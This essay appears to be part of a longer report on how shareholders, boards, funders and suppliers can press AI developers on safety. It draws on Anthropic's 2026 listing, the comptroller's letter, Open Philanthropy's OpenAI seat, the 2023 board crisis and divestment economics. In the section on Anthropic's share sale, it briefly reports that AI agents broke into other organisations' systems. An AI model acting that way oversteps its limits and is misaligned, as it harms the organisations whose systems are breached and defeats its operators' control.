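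Several of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. Everyone in the model knows the size of the harm, h, whereas investors in AI developers disagree widely about how much harm a failure could do, and the developer knows more than any of them. The model also gives shareholders a binding vote on the question at issue, while most US shareholder proposals are only advisory. Finally, it assumes that investors weigh the cost of precautions against the harm. An investor who counted only the harm would vote for precautions that cost more than they save.

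Someone also has to put the question to a shareholder vote, which costs money, and no small shareholder would find it worthwhile. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that funds could do it to attract customers who care about such issues. That seemed promising when they wrote, because the share of environmental and social proposals that won a majority had risen from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021. Support has since fallen sharply.

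### How often shareholder engagement works

Most investor engagement takes place in letters, calls and meetings, well before any vote. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li obtained one large asset manager's private records of these exchanges. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) summarises the results, which cover 2,152 sequences of contact with 613 listed US companies between 1999 and 2009.

The manager got what it wanted 18% of the time. It succeeded in 24% of cases on corporate governance, such as executive pay and board structure. On environmental and social questions, which are closer to AI safety, it succeeded in 13%, and those cases took more rounds of contact. A success took about a year and a half on average from the first approach, and an AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

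The manager itself recorded the successes, counting one whenever a company made the change it had asked for. An earlier draft, *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012), gives an example. The manager approached a technology company three times about its environmental record, and logged a "milestone" when the company announced a plan to take back and recycle its products. But Greenpeace had been publicly demanding greener behaviour from the company before the manager's first approach. The manager's requests may have been decisive, or the company might have announced the plan without them.

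The manager favoured large, mature companies that were performing poorly and had reputations to protect, and it was more likely to succeed where a company had the means to change. The success rate for companies in general could therefore be lower. All the data also comes from a single investor, which was committed to responsible investment and willing to open its files.

The share prices suggest a more serious limit. In the year after first contact, shares in companies that made the requested changes returned 7.1% more than comparable shares, while shares in companies that refused showed no unusual movement. That is good news for the manager's clients, but it also suggests many of the changes were profitable. The hard cases in AI are precautions that cost the developer money or delay its work and mostly benefit other people, and an 18% success rate on profitable requests is weak evidence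 of how often developers would agree to those.

Later work has addressed some of these problems. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakas and Li, 2018) studied many investors instead of one, covering 1,671 joint dialogues in which 225 investment organisations approached 964 listed companies around the world between 2007 and 2017. Broccardo and colleagues also cite research by Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, which found that companies targeted by environmental activists went on to release less toxic waste and less greenhouse gas. This is better evidence that engagement can change what a company does, because it uses pollution data from individual plants instead of an investor's own notes. The AI equivalent would be a fall in the number of serious incidents, counted by someone other than the developer or its shareholders.

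Karakaş also reports that the manager succeeded more often when it worked with other active investors or interested groups, a result that matters to a small partner. Working with others helped most on environmental and social requests.

### Who can vote at Anthropic

Broccardo and colleagues foresaw that founders who expect trouble from shareholders might write a company's charter to keep them out of its decisions. Anthropic went public in November 2026 with such a charter. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists all five classes of shares described in the prospectus.

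| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, and the founders for their personal stakes | One vote per share |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic | Elects and removes a majority of the board; otherwise generally no vote |
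| N | Mostly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A vote on a narrow set of issues |

The founders' share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide. If they can't form a majority, the share generally follows the Class A votes, so outside shareholders could decide a question only when the founders fail to agree. The arrangement ends after a transition period if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row.

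Voting power at Anthropic has little to do with ownership. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, by a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). At the other extreme, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and four other technology companies bought $26 billion of shares alongside the listing, but these were non-voting Class N shares, according to *Anthropic-IPO*, a German market report. Some of the suppliers that Anthropic would find hardest to replace therefore have no vote at its shareholder meetings, and any influence they have comes from providing chips and computing capacity.

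Anthropic justifies these arrangements by saying that commercial pressure could otherwise push it away from its mission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a draft prospectus that describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic tells investors it may delay or give up profitable opportunities to serve that purpose.

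The voting model supports this structure better than one might expect. If most people who buy shares in a $2 trillion company want only a return, they would reject every costly precaution under ordinary voting. Each of the seven founders owns roughly 1.4% of Anthropic, so each would lose about $140 million in the example of stricter testing. A λ of 0.007 would still be enough for a founder to vote yes, which seems little to ask of people who have said for years that safety is the point of the company.

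Outside shareholders, however, have to take the founders' λ on trust. They can't change the outcome "regardless of how they vote", according to the prospectus quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. A founder-controlled company can also be wrong for a long time. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, activist shareholders spent years raising children's safety at annual meetings while the company resisted them. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter.

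Unlike Meta's shareholders, Anthropic's at least have the trust between them and the founders. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace the directors who could, so the trustees would be the obvious people to receive a partner's evidence of a serious failure. But outsiders don't choose the trustees. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), calls people in this position "agents without principals". The paper, written before the prospectus came out, also notes a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of stockholders end the trust's power. Fried and Reiter think it protects investors from reckless trustees, but also makes the trustees less able to stand up to investors. Shareholders who dislike a costly precaution may be better placed to use the kill switch than those who want one.

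### The comptroller's letter

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, tried to influence Anthropic before its shares went on sale. He oversees pension funds with about $330 billion in assets for more than 750,000 people. In October 2026 he wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking the company to pause the listing until it had fully addressed concerns about safety and governance. Teleborsa's *Anthropic dialoga con Comptroller di New York dopo la lettera* (2026) adds that Levine thought the safety agreement several AI companies had signed with the Trump administration in September was not enough.

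The funds had about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic through private equity holdings, CNA reported, or about 0.002% of their assets. Under the model, Levine was almost the ideal voter, because the funds own a little of nearly everything and a costly precaution at one company would barely affect his members' pensions. But he had no vote before the listing, and the founders could outvote him afterwards.

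Levine also could not credibly threaten to divest. The city's funds track the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, and a spokesperson for his office acknowledged in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* that they would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index. Anthropic could therefore expect the funds to buy more of its shares whether or not it did what he asked. He could have proposed changing the funds' investment policy to exclude the company. That would have been slow and probably contentious, but it would have given Anthropic a possible consequence to consider.

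Levine also put his argument in financial terms. He told an interviewer that a catastrophe far worse than any so far would be disastrous for the share price if it struck after the listing. Pension trustees usually have to argue this way because the law requires them to serve their members' financial interests. This limits what they can ask for, since it is hard to make a financial case for a precaution that protects strangers but does nothing for the share price. Such precautions are also the ones that most need someone outside the company to push for them.

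Anthropic opened talks with Levine within days of the letter, according to a Bloomberg report that Teleborsa cites. The talks did not delay the listing, which went ahead on November 19, about five weeks after the letter, and drew plenty of buyers.

SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, made a similar request on October 21, when it wrote to Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan urging each bank to postpone Anthropic's listing. On November 10 it warned prospective investors to be cautious, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page. Writing to the banks was a shrewd choice, because Anthropic needed underwriters and the banks could have refused. But refusing would have lost them fees, and SOC had little to offer in return.

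A bigger coalition might not have changed the outcome. In May, Levine had joined New York State's comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's public pension fund, in objecting to the voting structure that SpaceX reportedly planned for its own listing. Together they managed more than $1 trillion (NYC Comptroller, 2026). SpaceX still went public in June with power concentrated in Elon Musk. Large funds can look powerful in a joint letter but have nothing specific to withhold, especially when other investors want the shares.

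Anthropic's listing gave outsiders more information. The prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors, including a warning that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. US securities law makes Anthropic liable if the prospectus misleads investors, so readers have more reason to rely on it than on a blog post. Public shareholders can therefore learn a good deal about the risks, but their votes on them have no effect.

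### A grantmaker on OpenAI's board

A seat on the board is a much stronger form of voice, since directors can question executives and vote on who runs the company. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory less than two years old. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were responsible for overseeing safety and governance.

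Open Philanthropy said openly that it funded OpenAI mainly to gain influence. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and less from the research its money paid for. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI widely, which it thought might make the risks worse. It believed OpenAI could become one of the most important AI developers, and wanted a say in OpenAI's approach to safety. It also hoped to learn more about AI research from the inside.

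While Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI made two important decisions that fitted Open Philanthropy's aims. It adopted a charter in which it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm, capped its investors' returns and kept the nonprofit board in control. It is hard to show that either decision would have been different without him, because board discussions are private and several of OpenAI's own leaders wanted the same things.

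Karnofsky held the board seat only until 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario founded Anthropic with several other former OpenAI staff. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that same year and in 2023 voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive. Her place on the board may therefore be the clearest sign of the grantmaker's influence.

Critics objected to the grant from the start. OpenAI had announced $1 billion in pledges, so some thought $30 million made little difference to its budget and that Open Philanthropy mainly contributed respectability. Open Philanthropy's support signaled to researchers who worried about AI that OpenAI was a good place to work. If those researchers then made OpenAI more capable, the grant could have sped up the risks it was supposed to reduce. Open Philanthropy also had a conflict of interest, which it disclosed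 at the time. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

The complaint about the grant's size looks weaker in hindsight. OpenAI later said it had received around $130 million in total donations, far less than was pledged, which would make this grant nearly a quarter of the total. Open Philanthropy therefore probably had more leverage than people realised in 2017. That leverage faded when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, because no charitable grant could have mattered much to OpenAI's budget after that.

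The complaint about respectability is harder to answer. A seat gives one person a voice in private, but the public endorsement remains after that person leaves. On balance, the grant seems to have been a reasonable bet in 2017, but to have achieved less than its supporters hoped. A funder considering the same deal today would be wise to agree in advance on what happens to the seat when the money runs out.

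### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do this because OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors knew that when they put in their money.

Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Within three days its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion was in doubt. Five days after the firing, the board agreed to take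 him back. Toner and two of the others who had voted against him lost their seats.

Microsoft got this result without a vote on OpenAI's board. It supplied the computing power OpenAI ran on, already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology, and could offer OpenAI's staff jobs. It could credibly threaten to leave because it could have rebuilt a good part of OpenAI itself. Afterwards it gained a non-voting observer's seat on the new board, which it gave up in 2024.

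People disagree about whether this was a defeat for safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's mission required it. WilmerHale, the law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a collapse of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the distinction between trust and safety matters less than it seems, because a board can't oversee safety if the chief executive doesn't tell it the truth.

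The partners with the most influence used it to restore the executive whom the board had removed, and the directors' legal authority turned out to have little effect without money, computing power or staff behind it. In Microsoft's defence, the board never gave a convincing public explanation. Microsoft also had thousands of customers depending on OpenAI's models, so it had good reason to stop the company collapsing over a weekend, and any large customer might have done the same.

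Fried and Reiter put more of the blame on the directors. They compare the episode with a dispute at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. In 2000, Unilever had agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. After a long fight, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases the directors hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they intended.

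That describes both outcomes fairly, but two cases can't settle whether guardians are a bad idea or need more powerful allies. The second possibility is more useful to a partner that stays with a developer to improve its safety. When the board and the chief executive fall out, the partner will have to choose a side within days. A cloud supplier or large investor that has already decided to hear the directors' reasons before backing anyone could give an overseer the time that OpenAI's board never had.

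### What makes voice real

Before deciding whether to stay, a partner can test how much influence it has, ideally with a specific request in mind, such as a longer pause in testing or access to the full records of an incident.

- Can its votes change a binding decision? A seat on the board counts, and so does a contract that requires the partner's consent before the developer acts. A minority of shares usually doesn't, and under a structure like Anthropic's even a majority of the public shares won't.
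- Will it learn of problems without relying on the developer's goodwill? A right to see incident records is worth more than a regular meeting with executives. The right also has to reach someone who understands the records, and if the partner depends on outside evaluators, their access needs checking too.
- What does it supply that the developer couldn't replace within a few months? Computing capacity and key staff often qualify. Money does so mainly when a developer is young or short of cash, or when the partner pays in stages.
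- Who would act with it, and what could they withhold? Ten pension funds that will all buy the shares anyway add up to a longer letter. A pension fund, a large customer and a group of senior researchers could each cause the developer a different problem.
- Could it really leave? It should know who would replace the developer's product, what breaking the contract would cost and whether its own board would approve. If it has never worked out the answers, the developer may well have done so already.

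## What leaving would change

A threat to leave gives a partner leverage only in proportion to the damage its departure would do. That damage depends largely on how much of what the partner withdraws would be supplied by someone else. If a bank cancels its subscription to a developer's model and another customer takes up the same computing capacity a week later, the developer loses a week of fees.

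Withdrawing money can hurt a company by raising its cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors. If enough investors refuse, the company may raise less in total, whatever return it offers. A public departure can also make customers, employees or officials reconsider their view of the company. Economists know most about the effect on the cost of capital, because they can study decades of divestment campaigns against tobacco, fossil fuels and apartheid South Africa.

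### Selling old shares and refusing new ones

When a pension fund sells its shares in an AI developer, the buyer's money goes to the fund. The developer has as much money as before and can train its next model as planned. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, point out that such a sale can change the company only indirectly, either because the new owner votes differently or because a lower share price makes the next fundraising more expensive. They don't expect much from the votes, since an investor who sells over a concern probably cares more about it than the buyer does.

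The lower price may not last either. Halstead explains in *Is impact investing impactful* that, on the usual view of large stock markets, a lower price attracts bargain hunters, who keep buying until it has fully recovered.

Refusing to buy new shares is different because that money would have gone to the company. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 included both new shares and existing ones. Buyers paid about $93.5 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders who sold some of their stock received the rest.

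Even refusing to invest new money often changes nothing, because a company with profitable plans can usually find another investor. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that money does the most good when it pays for something that would otherwise go unfunded. By that reasoning, giving $10 million to outside evaluators, whose work earns investors no return, would change more than withholding $10 million from a popular share sale.

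The price of existing shares still matters somewhat to the developer, because it pays its staff partly in shares and the market price sets the terms on which it can sell more. Economists have used a formula to try to estimate how much a boycott can move that price.

### The cost-of-capital formula

Berk and van Binsbergen compare two imaginary stock markets. In one, every investor cares only about risk and return. In the other, some investors refuse to hold the shares of "dirty" companies, so the remaining investors have to hold more of those shares than they would like. They will do so only if the price falls far enough to give them a better return. The extra return that the dirty companies must offer is approximately

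MRP × V × [γ / (1 − γ)] × (1 − ρ²)

where

- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return investors expect from shares compared with a safe asset. The paper uses 6%.
- V is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's total value, 27% in the paper.
- γ (gamma) is the fraction of all investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold dirty shares, 2% in the paper.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the returns on dirty shares and the returns on clean ones, 0.93 in the paper.

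With those figures the formula gives

0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02 / 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.000045

or 0.45 of a basis point, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. (The paper reports 0.44, presumably because its inputs were not rounded.) On the $91.6 billion that Anthropic received, it would come to about $4 million a year.

Two of the terms largely determine the result. The fraction γ / (1 − γ) is the amount each remaining investor has to absorb, which is small when only 2% of the money leaves. The last term measures how different the dirty shares are from everything else. At a correlation of 0.93, the two groups rise and fall almost together, so an investor who swaps clean shares for dirty ones takes on little extra risk and needs little extra return.

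The table shows how the result changes with other inputs. The first three rows are cases from the paper, and the last applies the same formula to the participation level that the economists say a boycott would need to have a significant effect.

| Case | V | γ | ρ | Extra cost of capital, in basis points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 27% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Highest industry estimate of ethical money | 27% | 33% | 0.93 | 10.6 |
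| A narrower group of dirty companies | 18% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Four fifths of all wealth refuses | 27% | 80% | 0.93 | About 88 |

They also tested the theory against share prices. Between 2002 and 2021, when a company joined an index of socially responsible US shares, its price rose by about 0.24%, which was too small to distinguish from chance. A rise of that size, spread over the long life of a share, would change the cost of capital by about one basis point.

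The formula describes a boycott of a quarter of the stock market, and applying it to one AI developer requires adding a term for volatility. The simple version omits this term because a large group of dirty companies is about as volatile as the market as a whole, but a single developer's shares would swing much more. As an invented example, suppose the developer makes up 3% of the market, its shares are three times as volatile as the market, and their correlation with other shares is only 0.5. The full formula squares the relative volatility, which multiplies the result by nine. If holders of 2% of all wealth refused the shares, the developer's cost of capital would rise by about 2.5 basis points. If holders of a third of all wealth refused, it would rise by about 60 basis points, or 0.6 of a percentage point. That increase is not trivial, but no campaign against an AI company has come close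 to winning over a third of investors.

### What the formula leaves out

Critics most dispute the assumption that everyone who hasn't joined the boycott stands ready to buy. Much of the money in the stock market is in passive funds, which hold every share in an index in proportion to its value and don't buy more because a price has dipped. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) adds such funds to the model, so that only active investors buy what the boycotters sell.

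A boycott can have a much larger effect when most other investors are passive. If boycotters hold 15% of the money, Berk and van Binsbergen's model spreads their shares over the other 85%. But if nine tenths of that 85% is passive, only 8.5% of the money is available to buy the shares, and each active investor has to absorb ten times as much. Cheng and colleagues simulate these conditions in a market of 500 companies, where green investors drop the five dirtiest each year for ten years. They find that exclusion raises the dirtiest companies' cost of capital by 18 to 24 basis points and cuts their share prices by 2.8% to 6.3%. With 30% of investors taking part, the cost of capital rises by 41 to 49 basis points. When few investors take part and half the rest are active, it rises by only one or two basis points, close to Berk and van Binsbergen's original estimate.

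The effect also grows if the shunned companies share a risk of their own. In the climate version of the model, a strict carbon policy hurts all the dirty companies at once, so the investors who take over their shares end up less diversified and want more compensation. Cheng and colleagues get increases of 93 to 136 basis points when that shared risk is large. AI developers plausibly share such a risk, since one disaster or one strict law could hurt them all. A boycott of the whole industry might therefore raise the cost of capital more than the original formula implies, but few funds that own broad indexes would join one.

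Both models assume that a boycotter sells because it dislikes the company, and that everyone knows this, so the sale reveals nothing about the business. This fits a city pension fund with a small holding reasonably well, but it fits poorly when a director resigns or a cloud company declines to invest after seeing the developer's incident records. Other investors would wonder what the departing partner knew, and the price could fall much further than either formula predicts. A partner with inside knowledge therefore has more influence through what its departure signals than through the money, provided people believe it left because of what it knew.

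### Studies of real boycotts

Campaigners cite the boycott of apartheid South Africa more often than any other case. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined how share prices moved when shareholders or legislators announced new pressure, and when companies announced they were leaving South Africa. It found little discernible effect on banks and companies with South African operations. The paper's explanation is that these companies did so little business in South Africa that investors hardly cared whether they stayed.

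That explanation makes the study less discouraging for a campaign against an AI developer than it first appears. A carmaker could give up its South African factory and remain a carmaker, but building powerful AI is Anthropic's and OpenAI's entire business. Pressure on that business would threaten all of the company's revenue, so the company would also fight much harder to keep it. South Africa's experience with lenders was also quite different from its experience with shareholders. When Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans in 1985 and other banks followed, the government suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt within weeks.

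A boycott by lenders has more force than one by shareholders because loans have to be renewed, and a bank that knows the borrower is harder to replace than an anonymous shareholder. In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (2022), Kacperczyk and Peydró compared high-emission companies whose banks had made climate commitments with similar companies whose banks had not. The first group received less credit, cut back its investment and became smaller, so other lenders did not fully replace the lost credit. But its environmental performance did not improve.

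The largest estimates come from shares that many institutions are embarrassed to own. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Hong and Kacperczyk, which found that investors in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies earned about 250 basis points more each year than investors in other companies. If stigma caused that whole difference, the equivalent for Anthropic would be about $2.3 billion a year on the money it received in November, instead of $4 million. But tobacco companies also faced ruinous lawsuits for much of the period, and shareholders want higher returns for that risk whether or not they disapprove of smoking. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' model, the risk of future climate policy can raise the return on shares in high-carbon companies by more than the boycott does.

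Managers may act on what they believe about their cost of capital, even if market data don't support that belief. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2023) cites a study of companies' quarterly calls with investors, in which managers of high-emission companies perceived that their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to cleaner companies between 2016 and 2021. That is hundreds of times Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate. Some of the gap may reflect real business risks, but an executive who believes the number will use it when deciding what to build.

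Stigma can also work through politics. *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) reviewed earlier divestment campaigns and concluded that they caused little direct loss of money, but that restrictive laws followed almost all of them. The campaigns may deserve only some of the credit for those laws, because people tend to organise campaigns when public opinion is already turning. Still, an investor whose sale of a stake takes no money away from a developer may help persuade a legislature, which can do far more.

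### When expensive capital makes a company worse

Suppose a boycott did substantially raise a developer's cost of capital. Hartzmark and Shue argue that this can make a harmful company more harmful, because a company that pays more for capital puts more weight on short-term returns.

Their model values a project by the cash it will produce next year, C, the rate at which that cash will grow, g, and the cost of capital, r:

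value = C / (r − g)

In a made-up example, a company is choosing between two projects. The quick one pays $10 million next year and every year after. The careful one needs new equipment, so it pays only $5 million next year, but its payments grow by 5% a year. At a cost of capital of 10%, both are worth $100 million. If the cost of capital rises to 11%, the quick project is worth $91 million and the careful one $83 million. The company then prefers the quick project, even though neither project has changed.

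To see whether companies behave this way, Hartzmark and Shue divided US companies into five groups by their greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, using data from 2002 to 2020. The average company in the dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the average company in the cleanest. Dirty companies cut their emissions per dollar after good years and raised them when they were in financial trouble, while clean companies changed little either way. To check whether cleaner production had caused the good years, the economists also looked at the returns of the other companies in each company's industry, and found the same pattern.

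Their example is Martin Marietta, which makes heavy building materials. Between 2016 and 2019 it cut its emissions from 0.84 to 0.77 tons per ton of cement by investing in cleaner methods. If a lack of money made it return to its 2016 emissions rate, it would release about a million extra tons a year, 30 times the total emissions of Travelers, an insurer that sustainable funds favor.

AI developers also choose between quick and careful projects. Isolating test environments properly, or spending two more months on evaluation before a release, costs money now and brings benefits later, if at all. A developer under financial pressure could cut this work first. Nobody has measured whether AI companies do this, so the argument rests on an analogy, though the incentive is clear.

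Hartzmark and Shue's study has two limits. First, it used every kind of change in the cost of capital, most of which had nothing to do with boycotts, and a boycott can also reward companies that improve. They say in a later version that even if raising the cost of capital does harm, a boycott's overall effect need not be harmful. Second, and more important for AI, they measured emissions per dollar of revenue because they assumed that society still needs cement and food. Someone worried about catastrophic accidents may care more about how powerful the largest model is than about how much care the developer takes per dollar. A developer that can afford only a smaller model might do less damage even with worse safeguards. An investor who wants AI development to slow down would count that as a success, unless a rival with more money builds the larger model anyway.

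Divestment can't both have no effect on a company's cost of capital and make the company worse by raising that cost, though its opponents sometimes argue both. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right about the size of the effect, a boycott is too weak to do the harm that Hartzmark and Shue describe.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic listed its shares after a summer in which its own agents and OpenAI's had broken into other organisations' systems. These safety failures did not put investors off. Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for between $70 and $78 each, but sold them for $83, about 6% above the top of that range, and offered roughly a fifth more of them than it had first marketed. The sale raised $81.3 billion. The banks then used their option to buy additional shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion, and a separate sale of non-voting shares to seven technology companies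 brought it to $119.5 billion.

Investors placed orders for nearly seven times the shares available, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. The orders totaled roughly $500 billion, but that figure exaggerates how much people wanted to invest. The banks had warned some buyers that they would get fewer shares than they expected, and a fund that expects to receive a fifth of what it asks for has good reason to ask for five times what it wants. Some investors were offering to pass on part of their allocation. The investment firm Altimeter asked for $5 billion of shares, the largest request in its history, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*. Nobody outside the sale knows how much it hoped to get.

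Even if only a third of the orders were serious, they amounted to about $167 billion, twice what the main sale needed. About half of those serious buyers would have had to withdraw before Anthropic had any difficulty selling its shares at $83. If that many had withdrawn, Anthropic could have lowered the price.

The $7 million exposure of New York City's pension funds equals 0.0075% of the $93.5 billion share sale. Even that figure overstates the effect of leaving, because selling the city's existing stake would have passed it to another investor without reducing the amount raised in the share sale.

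The same $7 million would cover about 52 minutes of the payments Anthropic had committed to make in the twelve months from September 30. Those payments came to $70.7 billion, out of about $900.9 billion in committed purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

A complete failure of the sale would not have stopped Anthropic quickly either. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* reports that the company already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to meet nearly two years of those commitments at the first year's rate. Anthropic will have to pay for the remaining $830 billion out of future sales and fundraising, so a broad refusal to invest would hurt much more in 2029 than in 2026.

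Investors changed their minds about Anthropic during the autumn for financial reasons. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, but lowered the figure to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances later that month. A partner hoping to influence the share price would do better to show that a safety failure will lose the company customers or bring fines than to announce its disapproval.

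OpenAI's experience gives slightly more support to the view that failures affect fundraising. It had also planned to go public in 2026, but WLRN reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing after the Hugging Face incident. Private investors then provided $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised, so it didn't fully replace what a listing might have brought in. But OpenAI chose to wait, and it may raise the rest next year.

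### What is harder to replace than money

Any investor's dollar will buy the same chips, which is why dollars are easy to replace. A developer's other needs are more specific.

Computing capacity is the clearest case, because a cloud company has to obtain chips, find electricity and build data centres before it can offer much of it, and other developers have often reserved what already exists. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), that its computing providers rely on outside credit, and that if this credit becomes unavailable, "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A bank that lends to a data-centre builder may therefore have more influence over Anthropic than a much larger fund that owns Anthropic shares. A one-percentage-point rise in interest rates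 also matters more to a builder with heavy debts and thin margins than to a developer whose revenue grew by 47% in three months.

The same cloud companies sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. Sales through their online marketplaces brought in about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 48% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023, according to Financial Express. If a cloud provider stops offering Claude, Anthropic's AI model, businesses that buy through that provider may not bother to sign a separate contract with Anthropic. Individual customers have much less influence. The five largest together account for about a quarter of revenue, and none accounts for more than a tenth.

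The suppliers could lose a lot of money by using this power. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic, and Google owns 13.7%. Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion at the sale price, so if its departure cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its shares, in addition to the lost business. Both companies also build competing models, which gives them a commercial reason to leave and would make others doubt them if they said they were leaving over safety.

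When one insurer refuses to renew a developer's cover, another may offer it at a higher premium. But insurers study the same incidents and often pass part of their risk to the same reinsurers, so one refusal can lead to others and leave the developer without the cover its large customers require.

Skilled evaluation costs very little compared with computing, but it is scarce. If METR stopped working with a developer, few organisations could do the same job, and they would need time to learn the company's systems. The developer might also prefer a replacement that asks easier questions. Outside testing could therefore appear to have resumed well before the new evaluator was able to test the systems properly.

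Large backers would be much harder to replace if several acted together. The seven technology companies that bought Anthropic's non-voting shares supplied $26 billion, about 22% of everything it raised. Given the demand, ordinary investors could probably have supplied that money, but not the chips, memory and cloud capacity that the same seven companies sell. Anthropic would find it very hard to refuse a condition set jointly by even three of them, such as outside testing before each major release. Agreement would be difficult, though, because each company gains if the others hold back and it fills the orders they gave up. Microsoft by itself exerted that kind of pressure on OpenAI in 2023.

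### The same developer, three departures

A simple calculation shows how much replacement matters. Take an invented developer with revenue of $60 billion a year. The revenue it loses in the first year after a partner leaves is roughly

annual revenue × the share that depends on the partner × the average part of that share left unreplaced over the year

If a small shareholder sells $7 million of stock in an AI developer, the developer loses nothing, because none of its revenue depends on the shareholder and another investor owns the shares by the end of the day.

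Suppose a developer's main cloud supplier provides 40% of its computing capacity and leaves without notice. The developer replaces that capacity steadily over twelve months, so on average it lacks half of what the supplier provided. If revenue falls in line with capacity, the developer loses $12 billion of its $60 billion annual revenue ($60 billion × 0.4 × 0.5).

The developer's only outside evaluator also leaves. Customers who account for 10% of revenue require an independent safety assessment, and they stop buying for the six months it takes a new evaluator to produce one. The developer loses $60 billion × 0.1 × 0.5, or $3 billion, in revenue.

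| Who leaves | Time to replace | Revenue lost in the first year | Likely effect on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small shareholder | Less than a day | None | None |
| Main cloud supplier | A year | $12 billion | Slower training of new models, with pressure to cut testing as well |
| Only outside evaluator | Six months | $3 billion | Faults that the evaluator would have caught go unnoticed |

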